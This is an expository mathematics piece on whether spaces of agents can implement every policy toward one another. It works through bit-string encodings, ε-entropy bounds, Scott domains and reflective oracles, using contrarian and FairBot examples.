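Infinite bit strings can name all the policies in this compact space. The first few bits specify a rough record, the next few specify a more accurate one that fits the first, and so on. Two strings that agree on many initial bits name similar policies. If the agents are themselves infinite bit strings, we can let f(a, b) be the probability that the policy named by a assigns to opponent b. This function is continuous, and every policy with the chosen modulus is f(a, ·) for some a.

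Simmons gave this argument for bit strings, but a similar one works for every uncountable compact metric space. Such a space has a continuous map onto [0,1], and the Hahn–Mazurkiewicz theorem gives a continuous map from [0,1] onto the policies with the chosen modulus. The theorem applies because any mixture of two such policies has the same modulus. Countable spaces have too few agents even for the constant policies.

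The earlier diagonal argument for bit strings does not contradict this. The contrarian policy it constructs is continuous and no agent follows it, but it needs more accurate input than the fixed modulus allows. Fixed points also no longer matter. If agents choose compass directions instead of probabilities, bit-string agents can still, between them, follow every policy with a fixed modulus, although the circle test shows that they cannot follow every continuous one.

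### Agents as tables of answers

Suppose each agent reads the first n bits of its opponent and answers yes or no. There are 2^n possible readings, so there are 2^(2^n) possible policies. If an agent's policy depends only on its own first m bits, the agents can have at most 2^m different policies. For every possible policy to belong to some agent, m must therefore be at least 2^n.

This number of bits is also enough, because an agent can be a table of its answers. For n = 3, the agent 00001111 answers 0 to opponents that begin with 000, 001, 010 or 011, and 1 to all others.

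| Bits read (n) | Number of policies | Bits per agent (2^n) | Share of the opponent read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 8 | 3 in 8 |
| 10 | about 1.8 × 10^308 | 1,024 | about 1 in 100 |
| 30 | a number with about 323 million digits | 1,073,741,824 | about 1 in 36 million |

Simmons's estimate is one exponential too large, because it treats the number of policies as the number of bits. For n = 3, it gives about 250 bits per agent instead of 8. Simmons's conclusion that such agents are not feasible still holds for larger n, since even with the correction each agent would need about 10^30 bits at n = 100.

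### What agents can learn about each other

No agent in this model can read the whole of another. Each agent reads n bits, which are its opponent's answers to n of the 2^n kinds of agent. For n = 3, every agent sees how its opponent treats agents that begin with 000, 001 and 010, but an agent that begins with 111 can't find out how its opponent will treat it.

The agent 00001111 happens to treat each opponent as that opponent treats it, which makes it a yes-or-no version of FairBot. It copies the opponent's first bit, which is the opponent's answer to agents that begin with 000, and 00001111 is one of those agents. If 1 means "cooperate", it defects against its own copy.

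The contrarian has to find out what each opponent does against a copy of itself. If the opponent begins with 111, its eighth bit gives that answer, but no agent reads the eighth bit.

The problem remains even if agents can choose which bits to read. Suppose an agent may look up any 30 bits of its opponent, choosing each one based on the bits it has already read. Its policy is a decision tree with about a billion branching points, each storing the position of a bit to look up. About 40 billion bits per agent are enough to encode any such policy, and a position in an agent of that size takes 36 bits to write down. To work out how the opponent would treat it, an agent would have to follow the opponent's tree through 30 branching points and read the answer at the end. This takes 1,081 bits of the opponent, but the agent may read only 30.

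Some shortfall of this kind is unavoidable. If 30 bits were always enough to find out how an opponent treats its own copy, the contrarian's policy would need only 30 bits too. Some agent would then follow that policy, which is impossible.

### Counting policies with probabilities

Suppose now that the opponents are numbers between 0 and 1 and the policies are 1-Lipschitz. We need between 99 and 106 bits to specify any such policy to within 0.01.

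For the lower bound, we divide the interval into 99 equal pieces and consider policies that start at probability 1/2 and rise or fall with slope 1 on each piece. Nearly all of these 2^99 zigzags stay between 0 and 1. Two different zigzags are 2/99 apart at the end of the first piece on which they differ, so no approximation can be within 0.01 of both. The zigzags therefore need different descriptions, which takes at least 99 bits.

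For the upper bound, we use 6 bits to place the policy's starting probability in one of 50 bands of height 0.02. We then divide the interval into 100 pieces and use one bit per piece to record whether the band slopes up or down. We can always choose the direction so that the policy stays inside the band, because the policy is never steeper than the band. The middle of the band is then within 0.01 of the policy.

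Specifying a policy to within ε generally takes about 1/ε bits. This count goes back to Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (1959). If the agents are also numbers between 0 and 1, an agent's number must be known to about 30 decimal places to determine its policy to within 0.01. The agent needs only about two decimal places of its opponent's number to respond with that accuracy. For an accuracy of 0.001, the agent's number must be known to about 300 places and its opponent's to about three.

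*Entropies of Several Sets of Real Valued Functions* (Clements, 1963) gives the corresponding result for other degrees of smoothness. If policies may be as steep as the square root function is near 0, the number of bits grows like 1/ε². If the slope of each policy can change only at a limited rate, the number grows like 1/√ε. The paper also proves that these rates hold if we measure the average error over all opponents instead of the largest error. Allowing an agent to be badly wrong about a few opponents therefore reduces the number of bits by at most a constant factor.

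When an opponent is described by d numbers, the number of bits required is of the order of (1/ε)^d, which rises steeply with d. For example, let ε = 0.01, and let the distance between two opponents be the largest difference in any of their numbers. Taking 25 evenly spaced values for each number gives 25^d opponents. At each of them, a policy may or may not have a bump of height 1/48, and the bumps are narrow enough not to overlap. Each choice changes the policy by more than 0.02 somewhere, so it requires a separate bit. Three numbers therefore require at least 15,625 bits, and ten require more than 95 trillion.

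Lanthaler (2024), in *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators*, uses bumps in the same way to study neural networks whose inputs are functions. An agent that observes another agent's whole policy also has a function as its input. Suppose the observed policy is 1-Lipschitz on [0,1], so that about 100 bits describe it to within 0.01. Dividing [0,1] into 49 pieces gives nearly 2^49 possible zigzag policies, any two of them at least 2/49 apart. The observing agent may or may not react to each zigzag with a bump of height 1/49, so specifying its own policy to within 0.01 takes more than 500 trillion bits, even if that policy never magnifies differences between inputs.

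### How close can the two moduli be?

Simmons suspected that it would be too rigid to require the policy map, which takes each agent to its policy, to have exactly the same modulus as the policies themselves, and asked how close the two moduli could be. Lim and Ziegler give a general limit. If a map has modulus μ, specifying a point of its image to n bits of accuracy takes no more bits than specifying a point of its domain to μ(n) bits of accuracy. For bit strings with their usual distance, specifying a 1-Lipschitz policy to within 2^(−n) takes on the order of 2^n bits, so the policy map's modulus must be at least of this order. Kawamura and colleagues show that the limit is nearly attainable, because the points of every compact metric space can be named by bit strings with a modulus that matches the space's entropy up to a constant factor.

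The answer changes if we rescale the distances. Suppose that each time the distance between two strings halves, they must agree on exponentially more bits: 10 at first, then several thousand, then more than 2^1,000. The open sets stay the same. If the numbers of bits grow fast enough, each block of new bits has room for a record of the agent's policy at the previous level of accuracy. We can then ensure that agents within ε/8 of each other always have policies within ε of each other, while the fibres still include every 1-Lipschitz policy. This makes the two moduli nearly equal without making the agents any smaller.

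### Asking only for short programs

Most of the billion-bit tables in the example with n = 30 look random, and we could do without them. We might require only the policies computed by some program of at most L bits that halts on every opponent. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) such programs, so agents of L + 1 bits are enough for all of these policies. With L = 1,000, an agent needs 1,001 bits instead of a billion, and agents can read each other completely.

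This works because the exponential size comes from having to represent a whole class of policies. Lanthaler points out that a single function takes almost no bits to encode if the decoder is built to reproduce it. But someone must then build that decoder, which here is the function f(agent, opponent) that turns an agent's bits into behaviour.

We can use the contrarian to show that this f can't be simple. Suppose a program of k bits computes f. Adding a few instructions gives a program for the contrarian, which finds f(b, b) and does the opposite. No agent follows this policy, so the new program must be longer than L bits, and k must be at least L minus a constant. No single program can therefore take L as input and compute a suitable f for every L, because writing L into it would add only about log₂ L bits, leaving it shorter than this bound when L is large.

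The obvious candidate for f is to treat agent a as a program and run it on b, but some programs never halt. If we stop every program after t steps, a short program can compute f. The contrarian then runs out of time instead of bits, because it has to simulate a run that may itself take t steps and then reverse the answer. (Randomising oracles avoid this extra cost for machines with a time limit.)

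Program length is not a topological property, because a policy with a very short program can have the same modulus of continuity as a random table. Topological methods can still show that short descriptions are rare. Lanthaler's results imply a bound for 1-Lipschitz functions whose input is an observed 1-Lipschitz policy. Under any fixed scheme of n-bit descriptions, including programs, the error shrinks no faster than about 1/log n for all of these functions outside a set that is negligible in the sense of the Baire category theorem. Halving the error then means roughly squaring the number of bits.

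If program length is limited, a finite set of agents can carry out all the policies those programs compute, and if every set of these agents is open, continuity excludes nothing. Without a limit, the computable 1-Lipschitz policies come arbitrarily close to every 1-Lipschitz policy. If the space of agents is compact and the policy map is continuous, the policies that agents carry out form a compact set, which contains all its limits. If that set includes every computable 1-Lipschitz policy, it therefore also includes the uncomputable ones, such as Mennen's constant policy.

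## What does domain theory gain by letting an agent give no answer?

The models discussed so far require every agent to respond to every opponent, which excludes programs that never halt. Domain theory keeps such programs and treats "no answer yet" as a possible value. In *Domain Theory* (1994), Abramsky and Jung trace the theory to work that Dana Scott began in 1969 on the meaning of computer programs. They add that any discussion of computability must include partial functions, which have no value for some inputs.

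### Answers ordered by information

Suppose a program should output "cooperate" or "defect" but may run forever. Its result has three possible values: "cooperate", "defect" and ⊥, pronounced "bottom", which stands for no answer. We order these values by information, so ⊥ is below the other two, and neither of those is below the other. A running program starts at ⊥ and may move up to an answer, which it cannot then change or withdraw.

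A program that writes a string of bits can move up the order many times, for example from 0 to 01 to 011. If it never stops writing, its result is the infinite string that these finite strings approach. In the simplest definition, a domain is an ordered set with a bottom element in which every increasing sequence has a limit, the least element above all its terms.

A function between domains is monotone if more information in the input never removes or changes information in the output. It is Scott-continuous if it is monotone and its value at the limit of an increasing sequence is the limit of its values along the sequence. Any finite piece of output then depends on only a finite piece of input. Abramsky (2017), in *Intensionality, Definability and Computation*, illustrates the two conditions with functions on finite and infinite bit strings. In terms of agents, they are:

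- Cooperate if the string contains a 1, and otherwise give no answer. This policy is Scott-continuous.
- Cooperate if the string contains a 1, defect if it is an infinite string of 0s, and otherwise give no answer. This policy is monotone but not Scott-continuous, because the agent can defect only after reading infinitely many 0s.
- Cooperate if the string contains a 1, and otherwise defect. This policy is not even monotone, because the agent defects on 000 and would have to change its answer if the next bit were 1.

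Scott-continuous functions are the functions that are continuous in the Scott topology. A set is open in this topology if it contains everything above each of its members and, whenever it contains the limit of an increasing sequence, also contains some term of that sequence. The earlier two-point space of "halts" and "runs forever" is an example, with "runs forever" as the bottom element.

### What a program can find out from another program

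The Myhill–Shepherdson theorem of 1955 connects Scott continuity to computation. Suppose an agent F reads the code of an opponent, and this code computes a partial function that gives the opponent's reply in situations 0, 1, 2 and so on. F either cooperates or runs forever, and which it does depends only on the partial function, not on how the code is written. One partial function is below another if the second agrees with the first wherever the first has a value. By the theorem, F must be Scott-continuous with respect to this order.

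The proof uses the halting problem twice. Suppose first that F cooperates with opponents that compute f but not with those that compute some g above f. For any Turing machine T, we can write an opponent that works out f(n) while also running T, and outputs g(n) if T halts first. This opponent computes f if T runs forever and g if T halts. F would therefore cooperate exactly when T runs forever, but no program can confirm that for every T that runs forever. So F is monotone.

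Suppose that F cooperates with f but with no finite part of f. We can write an opponent that, in situation n, first runs T for n steps. If T has not halted by then, the opponent computes f(n). Otherwise it runs forever. The opponent computes all of f if T runs forever but only a finite part if T halts, so F would again detect that T runs forever.

The theorem also has a converse. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) states that every such operation on computable partial functions extends in exactly one way to an "effectively continuous" operation on all partial functions, and that every effectively continuous operation comes from a program. Aberth's function, with its accumulating peaks, shows that the corresponding theorem for real numbers has no such extension. *Some results related to the continuity problem* (2016) notes that the continuity result extends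 to certain ordered sets with limits, but that operations on codes need not be continuous in general, as an example of Richard Friedberg's shows.

The word "effectively" is essential because Scott-continuous policies, like other continuous policies, can be uncomputable. Scott continuity also does not account for the order in which a program works. Consider an agent that simulates its opponent in two situations and cooperates if the opponent cooperates in at least one. If it finishes the first simulation before starting the second, it may get stuck, so it has to alternate between them. Abramsky points out that this function is Scott-continuous but many programming languages cannot express it. Escardó's *Introduction to Real PCF* describes a small language, PCF, that can express every computable function in Scott's model once two parallel operations of this kind are added.

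### Building the agents in stages

The lambda calculus is a formal language in which any expression can be applied to any other, including itself. To model it, Scott wanted a domain D that is isomorphic to the domain of Scott-continuous functions from D to itself, so that its points could serve as both functions and inputs. nLab's *reflexive object* notes that, by Cantor's theorem, a plain set can be isomorphic to the set of all functions from itself to itself only if it has a single element. Scott avoided this restriction by allowing only continuous functions.

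The construction starts from any domain D₀. For agents, we can choose the three values "cooperate", "defect" and ⊥. D₁ contains the Scott-continuous functions from D₀ to itself, D₂ those from D₁ to itself, and so on. D₁ has 11 elements. Two of them are constant functions that give an action for every input, including ⊥. The other nine give ⊥ for ⊥ and may give any of the three values for "cooperate" and for "defect".

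To connect the stages, we need a map eₙ that embeds Dₙ in the next stage and a map pₙ that projects the next stage back to Dₙ. The embedding e₀ turns a value into the constant function with that value, and p₀ turns a function g into g(⊥). At later stages, we embed a function by projecting its input down a stage, applying the function and embedding the result. We project a function by embedding its input, applying the function and projecting the result. Embedding a point and then projecting it returns the same point, while projecting a point and then embedding it may lose information but never adds any. *Homomorphisms, Bilimits and Saturated Domains* calls such maps "projection pairs".

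A point x of the final domain, D∞, is a sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … in which each xₙ is the projection of xₙ₊₁. We can think of the entries as more and more detailed descriptions of one agent.

To apply x to y, we first apply each xₙ₊₁, a function on Dₙ, to yₙ, a point of Dₙ. The results x₁(y₀), x₂(y₁), x₃(y₂), … contain more and more information, and their limit is x(y), which is also a point of D∞. Every agent therefore gives a Scott-continuous function from D∞ to itself.

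Conversely, let F be any Scott-continuous function from D∞ to itself. We define xₙ₊₁ as the function that takes a point of Dₙ, embeds it in D∞, applies F and projects the result to Dₙ. These functions fit together into a point x of D∞. For each n, xₙ₊₁(yₙ) is F(yₙ) projected to Dₙ. As n grows, yₙ approaches y, so F(yₙ) approaches F(y) by continuity, and the projection removes less and less. Hence x(y) = F(y). If F came from an agent, this procedure returns the same agent. The points of D∞ therefore correspond one-to-one with the Scott-continuous functions from D∞ to itself, and the correspondence preserves order in both directions. In *Domain theory in univalent foundations I*, de Jong (2024) carries out the construction without the law of excluded middle or the axiom of choice, and has checked it by computer.

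An agent in D∞ responds to another agent with a third agent, but we want an action. We can let f(a, b) be the first entry of a(b), which is "cooperate", "defect" or ⊥ (no answer). D∞ then contains an agent for every Scott-continuous policy q towards the agents in D∞, as long as policies may give no answer. That agent responds to b with the copy of q(b) in D∞.

This step is a special case of a lemma in the discussion under Garrabrant's post. A space A is a retract of X if there are continuous maps s from A to X and r from X to A such that r(s(v)) = v for every v in A. By the lemma, if X has a continuous map onto its own function space and A is a retract of X, then X also has a continuous map onto the space of policies with values in A.

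### The contrarian gives no answer

With three values, the contrarian's reversal swaps "cooperate" and "defect" and leaves ⊥ unchanged. This map is Scott-continuous, so some agent u in D∞ follows the contrarian's policy. When u meets its own copy, f(u, u) must equal its own reversal, and only ⊥ does. The contrarian therefore never acts against itself, just as a program that tries to simulate itself runs forever. It still acts against other opponents, such as an agent that always cooperates, against which it defects.

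No other response can produce a contradiction either, because every Scott-continuous function r from a domain to itself has a fixed point. The sequence ⊥, r(⊥), r(r(⊥)), … increases, and its limit is the least fixed point, the one with the least information. According to Escardó, this fixed point varies continuously with r. Eisenstat proved that fixed points cannot be chosen continuously for functions on [0,1], which is why agents and policies can correspond exactly in a domain but not in Garrabrant's original setting.

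D∞ even satisfies the analogue of Garrabrant's stronger problem, so it contains a FairBot. Let b₀ be the agent that never answers, and let each bₙ₊₁ treat every opponent as that opponent treats bₙ. These agents increase towards a limit b, which treats every opponent as that opponent treats b. What bₙ does against its own copy depends on what bₙ₋₁ does against its own copy, and so on down to b₀, which never answers. Two copies of this FairBot therefore never answer each other.

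Monotonicity also prevents an agent from defecting when its opponent gives no answer but cooperating when the opponent cooperates. A real program could simulate its opponent for a million steps and defect if it has not found an answer. Its action would then depend on how fast the opponent's code runs, so it could treat two opponents differently even if they always behave the same way.

### Why order alone is not enough

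Requiring functions to be monotone is not enough to replace Scott continuity, although it does exclude the swap of 0 and 1 if we place 0 below 1. Trimble, in *Cantor's theorem for posets*, proves that no ordered set Y has a monotone map onto the set of all monotone functions from Y to {0,1}.

Neither the usual diagonal argument nor counting proves this. The diagonal argument fails because every monotone function from {0,1} to itself has a fixed point. Counting fails on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, …, where a monotone function to {0,1} is either always 0 or switches to 1 at some number, so there are only countably many such functions. The order causes the problem. If the number k represents the function that is always 1, so must every number after k, which leaves only k numbers to represent infinitely many other functions.

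For the general case, Trimble first uses the supposed map to construct an ordered set L and a monotone map φ from L onto the lower subsets of L, which are the subsets that contain everything below each of their members. For every lower set A, the elements x with φ(x) inside A have a greatest element s(A), and φ(s(A)) = A.

Let B be the union of the sets φ(x) over all x with x ∉ φ(x), and let y = s(B), so that φ(y) = B. This leads to a contradiction in three steps.

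1. The element y is not in B. If it were, y would belong to some φ(x) that does not contain x. Since φ(x) is inside B, x is at or below y. But then the lower set φ(x) would contain x.
2. Let t be the element s(A) for the set A of everything at or below y. Then t is not in φ(t). If it were, t would be at or below y, so φ(t) would be inside φ(y) = B. Since y is in φ(t), y would be in B, which contradicts step 1.
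3. Because t is not in φ(t), the set φ(t) is part of the union B. So y is in B after all, a contradiction.

A suitable map exists with Scott continuity, and it is easy to write down in a later model by Scott, which nLab describes. The agents are sets of whole numbers, and a larger set contains more information. We number all the finite sets and let each whole number encode a rule of the form "if the opponent contains finite set n, output m". For yes-or-no policies, we need only the rules that output 0, which we read as "cooperate".

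Let q be a Scott-continuous policy from these agents to {0,1}, where 1 means "cooperate". Every set is the limit of an increasing sequence of its finite subsets, so q cooperates with a set exactly when it cooperates with one of its finite subsets. The agent that contains a rule for each finite set with which q cooperates therefore carries out q.

Trimble's theorem still applies to this ordered set, because some monotone policies have no agent. One such policy is to cooperate with every infinite set and no finite set. More generally, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Continuous lattice*, Scott-continuous functions to {0,1} correspond to the Scott-open sets, while monotone functions to {0,1} correspond to all sets that contain everything above their members, of which there can be many more.

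### Why [0,1] is not a retract of a domain

Garrabrant's problem requires exact probabilities. A commenter on the post proposed obtaining them from the retract lemma, by finding a domain that maps onto its own function space and has [0,1] as a retract, but this does not work. Scott's *Continuous Lattices* (1971) proves that every space in which different points have different neighbourhoods is a subspace of a domain homeomorphic to its own function space, so one of these domains contains a copy of [0,1]. The lemma also needs a continuous map from the whole domain back onto [0,1], and no such map exists.

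Let r be a continuous map from a domain with the Scott topology to [0,1] with its usual topology. Suppose x is below y and r(x) ≠ r(y). Then some open interval U contains r(x) but not r(y). The points that r sends into U form a Scott-open set. This set contains x, so it also contains every point above x, including y. But then r(y) is in U, a contradiction. So r has the same value at any two comparable points. Since ⊥ is below every point, r is constant.

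The argument works for any Hausdorff space in place of [0,1]. By the same argument, no domain can solve Garrabrant's problem by itself. Every continuous policy from a domain to [0,1] is constant. The function f(agent, opponent) is continuous on a domain of pairs, so it must be constant too. All the agents then cooperate with the same probability, and no agent implements any of the other constant policies.

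The proposal does work if we replace the usual topology on [0,1] with the Scott topology for the numerical order. We can then use this domain as D₀, which is a retract of D∞. But a policy now provides only lower bounds on the probability of cooperating, and these bounds can rise as more information arrives. The contrarian's response 1 − p is no longer allowed, because it falls when p rises.

### Probabilities known only within an interval

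An agent can also give both a lower and an upper bound. The elements of the interval domain over [0,1] are the closed intervals inside [0,1], and a narrower interval contains more information. The bottom element is [0,1], which rules out no probability. The maximal elements are the intervals that contain a single number, and as a subspace of the domain they have the usual topology of [0,1]. Escardó (1996), in *PCF extended with real numbers*, calls all the intervals in such a domain "partial real numbers" and, on the whole real line, gives [3.14, 3.15] as a partial version of π.

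If we use the interval domain as D₀, then D∞ contains an agent for every Scott-continuous policy with intervals as values. The contrarian turns an interval [l, u] into [1 − u, 1 − l]. Any interval centred on 1/2, including the exact value 1/2, would be a consistent response to its own copy. But the construction starts from [0,1], and reversing that interval gives [0,1] again. The resulting contrarian therefore responds to its own copy with [0,1], which gives no information about how it treats that copy.

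A less extreme contrarian does reach an exact answer. Suppose it responds to p with 3/4 − p/2. Starting from [0,1], the intervals are [1/4, 3/4], [3/8, 5/8] and so on, each half as wide as the one before, and they converge to 1/2. A similar effect helps the agents that usually simulate their opponent but sometimes act without simulating it, because each further level of simulation changes the final probability less.

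Intervals also make a continuous choice of fixed point possible. The only fixed point of Szymik's ramp r_t is 2/3 for t below 1/3 and 1/3 for t above it. For t = 0.33, the first interval after [0,1] is [1/3, 2/3], and its lower end then rises by about 0.0033 per step until it reaches 2/3. For t = 0.34, the upper end falls to 1/3 instead. For t = 1/3, the interval stays at [1/3, 2/3]. The choice no longer has to jump from 2/3 to 1/3, because the interval at t = 1/3 contains both values.

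Partial numbers are also useful in programming, for a related reason. Escardó explains that no program can list all the computable real numbers, but a program can list all the computable partial ones. So if a program can check which texts belong to a language, and every numerical program in that language produces an exact number, the language cannot express every computable number. Adding a single ⊥ to the exact numbers is not enough, because a computation can get stuck after it has produced useful bounds.

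Garrabrant's agents, however, must give an exact probability for every opponent. A policy that gives an exact answer to ⊥ has to give the same answer to everyone, so we would have to leave some agents out to allow policies that vary with the opponent. D∞ has no set T that contains precisely the agents whose answers to every member of T are exact, though such a set would be a natural choice. If b were in T, then f(b, b) would be exact, and so would the contrarian's answer to b, which is 1 − f(b, b). The contrarian would therefore belong to T, but its answer to its own copy is [0,1], which is not exact.

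This argument does not rule out every smaller set of agents. Some set that omits the contrarian above might contain another agent that gives the same answers as the contrarian within the set and answers exactly 1/2 to its own copy. Domain theory does not show how to find such a set. Randomising oracles instead choose a probability where the computation does not determine one.

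## How do randomising oracles make a complete set of policies possible?

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced randomising oracles in *Reflective Oracles*. Eisenstat then used them to construct a set of agents that includes one for every policy its members can compute using the oracle.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

The machines in this model can flip coins and ask an oracle questions. Each question names a machine M and a rational number p, and asks roughly whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may use the same oracle. If M halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, a reflective oracle follows two rules:

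- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities. Repeated calls are independent, even on the same question.

A machine can query the oracle about whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, making 1 − x equal to 0. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, making 1 − x equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − x must be exactly 1/2. The oracle then answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, which the rules allow.

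Some ties require the oracle to answer 1 with a probability other than 1/2. Suppose another machine asks the oracle the same question about itself twice and outputs 1 exactly when both answers are 0. By the same reasoning, it must output 1 with probability exactly 1/2. If x is the probability that the oracle answers 1, then (1 − x)² = 1/2, so x is about 0.293. Both machines output 1 half of the time, but the oracle must answer the same question about them with different probabilities. Its answer at a tie can therefore depend on a machine's code, much as the result of an overlapping test can depend on a number's name.

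### Why such an oracle exists

The graph of the crude contrarian's response jumps over the line r(p) = p. If we allow every response from 0 to 1 at p = 1/2, a vertical segment fills the gap, and the graph meets the line at 1/2.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalises this idea. Let K be a non-empty, compact, convex set, where convex means that K contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Let F assign to each point of K a non-empty, closed, convex subset of K. Suppose F has a closed graph, meaning that if xₙ converges to x, yₙ converges to y and each yₙ belongs to F(xₙ), then y belongs to F(x). Then some point x of K belongs to F(x). Brouwer's theorem is the case in which every F(x) is a single point. Ky Fan extended Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces in 1952, and the existence proof for reflective oracles needs this version.

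In the proof, a point of K is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. It gives a probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question and a probability that each machine outputs 1. (A machine part-way through a computation counts as a separate machine.) These numbers need not fit together at first. F revises them as follows:

- For a question about M and p, the revised probability is 1 if the list gives M a probability above p, and 0 if it gives M a probability below p. If the two are equal, any revised probability from 0 to 1 is allowed.
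- For a machine that has halted, the revised probability is 1 or 0, according to its output. For any other machine, it comes from the probabilities listed for the states the machine may be in one step later. If that step is a call to the oracle, the listed answer probabilities supply the weights.

If a list is among its own revisions, the oracle's answers and the machines' behaviour are consistent with each other. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a list exists. Randomness is essential because the theorem requires the set of allowed values to be convex. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at a tie, that set would contain only 0 and 1, and so would not be convex.

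The proof also covers machines that may run forever. For such a machine M, the oracle answers 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. If neither holds, the rules don't specify the answer.

*Reflective Oracles* gives a more elementary proof, based on Nash equilibria, for finite sets of questions whose machines call the oracle a bounded number of times and only on questions in the set. Each question becomes a player, whose probability of choosing action 1 is the oracle's probability of answering 1. For the question (M, p), action 0 has payoff p, and action 1 has an expected payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1. Repeated calls are independent, so the game also needs extra players who choose action 1 with the same probability as the question's player but make their own random choices. A variant of Matching Pennies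 forces these probabilities to match. With n questions and at most B calls per machine, the game has n(2B + 1) players, so the machine that calls the oracle about itself twice needs five players.

Agents can also use the oracle to play equilibria. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1. It can describe a machine that simulates the environment once for each action and then outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. This is always a best action, because at a tie both actions are equally good. If the environment contains other agents of the same kind, the agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, the oracle has to answer yes to each player's question with probability 1/2. If a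 game has several equilibria, different equilibria correspond to different reflective oracles.

### Completing machines that may never halt

A list of all programs includes some that run forever on some inputs, and no program can reliably remove them. Eisenstat's "totalising lemma" instead converts any machine into one that halts with probability 1 and whose probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 are each at least as high as the original's.

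The completed machine performs a binary search. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, asks the oracle whether the original machine outputs 1 with probability greater than the midpoint, and flips a fair coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer and stops. On tails, it repeats the process on the upper half of the interval if the answer was 1 and on the lower half if it was 0.

For example, suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise never halts. The oracle must answer 1 to questions with p below 0.3 and 0 to questions with p above 0.8. Its answers in between are unconstrained, so suppose that it answers 1 up to 0.6 and 0 above that. The search then begins like this:

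| Midpoint | Oracle's answer | Interval after tails | Probability of having output 1 | Probability of having output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.625 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.5625 | 1 | 0.5625 to 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.375 |

After each round, the probability that the machine has already output 1 equals the lower end of the interval, and the probability that it has already output 0 equals 1 minus the upper end. The interval converges to 0.6, so the completed machine outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The oracle has in effect divided the missing probability of 0.5 between the two outputs.

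Another oracle might divide it differently. But the lower end of the interval rises only when the oracle answers 1, which never happens at a midpoint above 0.8. The upper end falls only when the oracle answers 0, which never happens at a midpoint below 0.3. The completed machine therefore outputs 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, whatever the oracle does. If the original machine had output 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, the completed machine would have to output 1 with probability 0.3, by the same reasoning. Completion doesn't change the output probabilities of machines that already halt with probability 1.

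The search takes two rounds on average. It never runs the original machine, so it cannot get stuck in that machine's computation.

### One machine for every policy

Each agent is a whole number, which stands for the program with that number. Let f(a, b) be the probability that the completed version of program a outputs 1 when given input b, where we read 1 as "cooperate". A single machine with access to the oracle can take any a and b and output 1 with probability f(a, b).

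A policy g is computable with the oracle if some program halts with probability 1 on every input b and outputs 1 with probability g(b). Completing that program does not change its output probabilities, so g is the policy of the agent with the program's number. So every policy that a machine can compute with this oracle is the policy of some agent.

The contrarian that cooperates with b with probability 1 − f(b, b) is one of these agents. It runs the completed version of b on input b and reverses the output, and it cooperates with its own copy with probability 1/2. Another agent, very similar to the crude contrarian, queries the oracle on whether f(b, b) is greater than 1/2, then defects if the answer is yes and cooperates if it is no. It follows the crude contrarian's rule unless f(b, b) is exactly 1/2. Against its own copy, it cooperates half the time, like the machine that contradicts the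 oracle. These agents can therefore switch abruptly between cooperation and defection, which a continuous response to f(b, b) would not allow, but the oracle's answer determines what they do at a tie.

Eisenstat calls the theorem an answer "in spirit" to the converse Lawvere problem because it replaces continuity with computability relative to the oracle. The agents are whole numbers, and the model doesn't define which of them are near each other. If every set of agents were open, there would be too many continuous policies for a countable set of agents. Eisenstat still finds the theorem as satisfying as a topological solution for studying agents that reason about each other. A commenter asked why it needed a new name when recursion theory already has a "utm property", the existence of a universal Turing machine, and Eisenstat agreed that the theorem is of this type.

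The same f solves a version of Garrabrant's stronger problem. Suppose a rule assigns a policy to every agent, and one machine with the oracle can carry out all these policies. By Kleene's recursion theorem, some program i behaves exactly like the program for the policy that the rule assigns to i. This program always halts, so completing it changes nothing, and agent i has the assigned policy. FairBot is one such agent, and the oracle determines how likely two copies of it are to cooperate.

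Eisenstat also derives Brouwer's theorem from the result. For any continuous function h from [0,1] to itself, an ordinary oracle can store a table for computing h, and some reflective oracle gives machines access to this table as well. One of the agents then cooperates with each b with probability h(f(b, b)), and Lawvere's theorem gives the fixed point as before. The argument extends to cubes of any dimension by treating each coordinate in the same way.

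The agent has to output 1 with probability exactly h(f(b, b)), although the oracle may give different answers about f(b, b) on different occasions. It keeps an interval that contains h(f(b, b)), starting with [0,1]. At each stage, it searches for evidence that the value lies in the lower two-thirds of the interval or in the upper two-thirds. The two ranges overlap, so the search ends with probability 1. If the agent discards the top third, then with probability 1/3 it outputs 0 and stops. If it discards the bottom third, then with probability 1/3 it outputs 1 and stops. Otherwise it continues with the remaining interval. As in the totalising procedure, the ends of the interval track the probabilities of the outputs so far. Random answers can affect which thirds the agent discards, but its overall probability of outputting 1 is always h(f(b, b)).

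Eisenstat points out that this derivation of Brouwer's theorem is circular, because our only proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's.

### A sequence that includes its own diagonal numbers

Joseph Miller's sequence achieves something similar without random answers. It contains every number between 0 and 1 that a program can compute from it, provided the program computes the same number from every name of the sequence. In Bauer and Hanson's presentation, a name is an infinite bit string containing the binary digits of all the terms. A sequence can have several names because some numbers have two binary expansions. For example, 1/2 is both 0.1000… and 0.0111….

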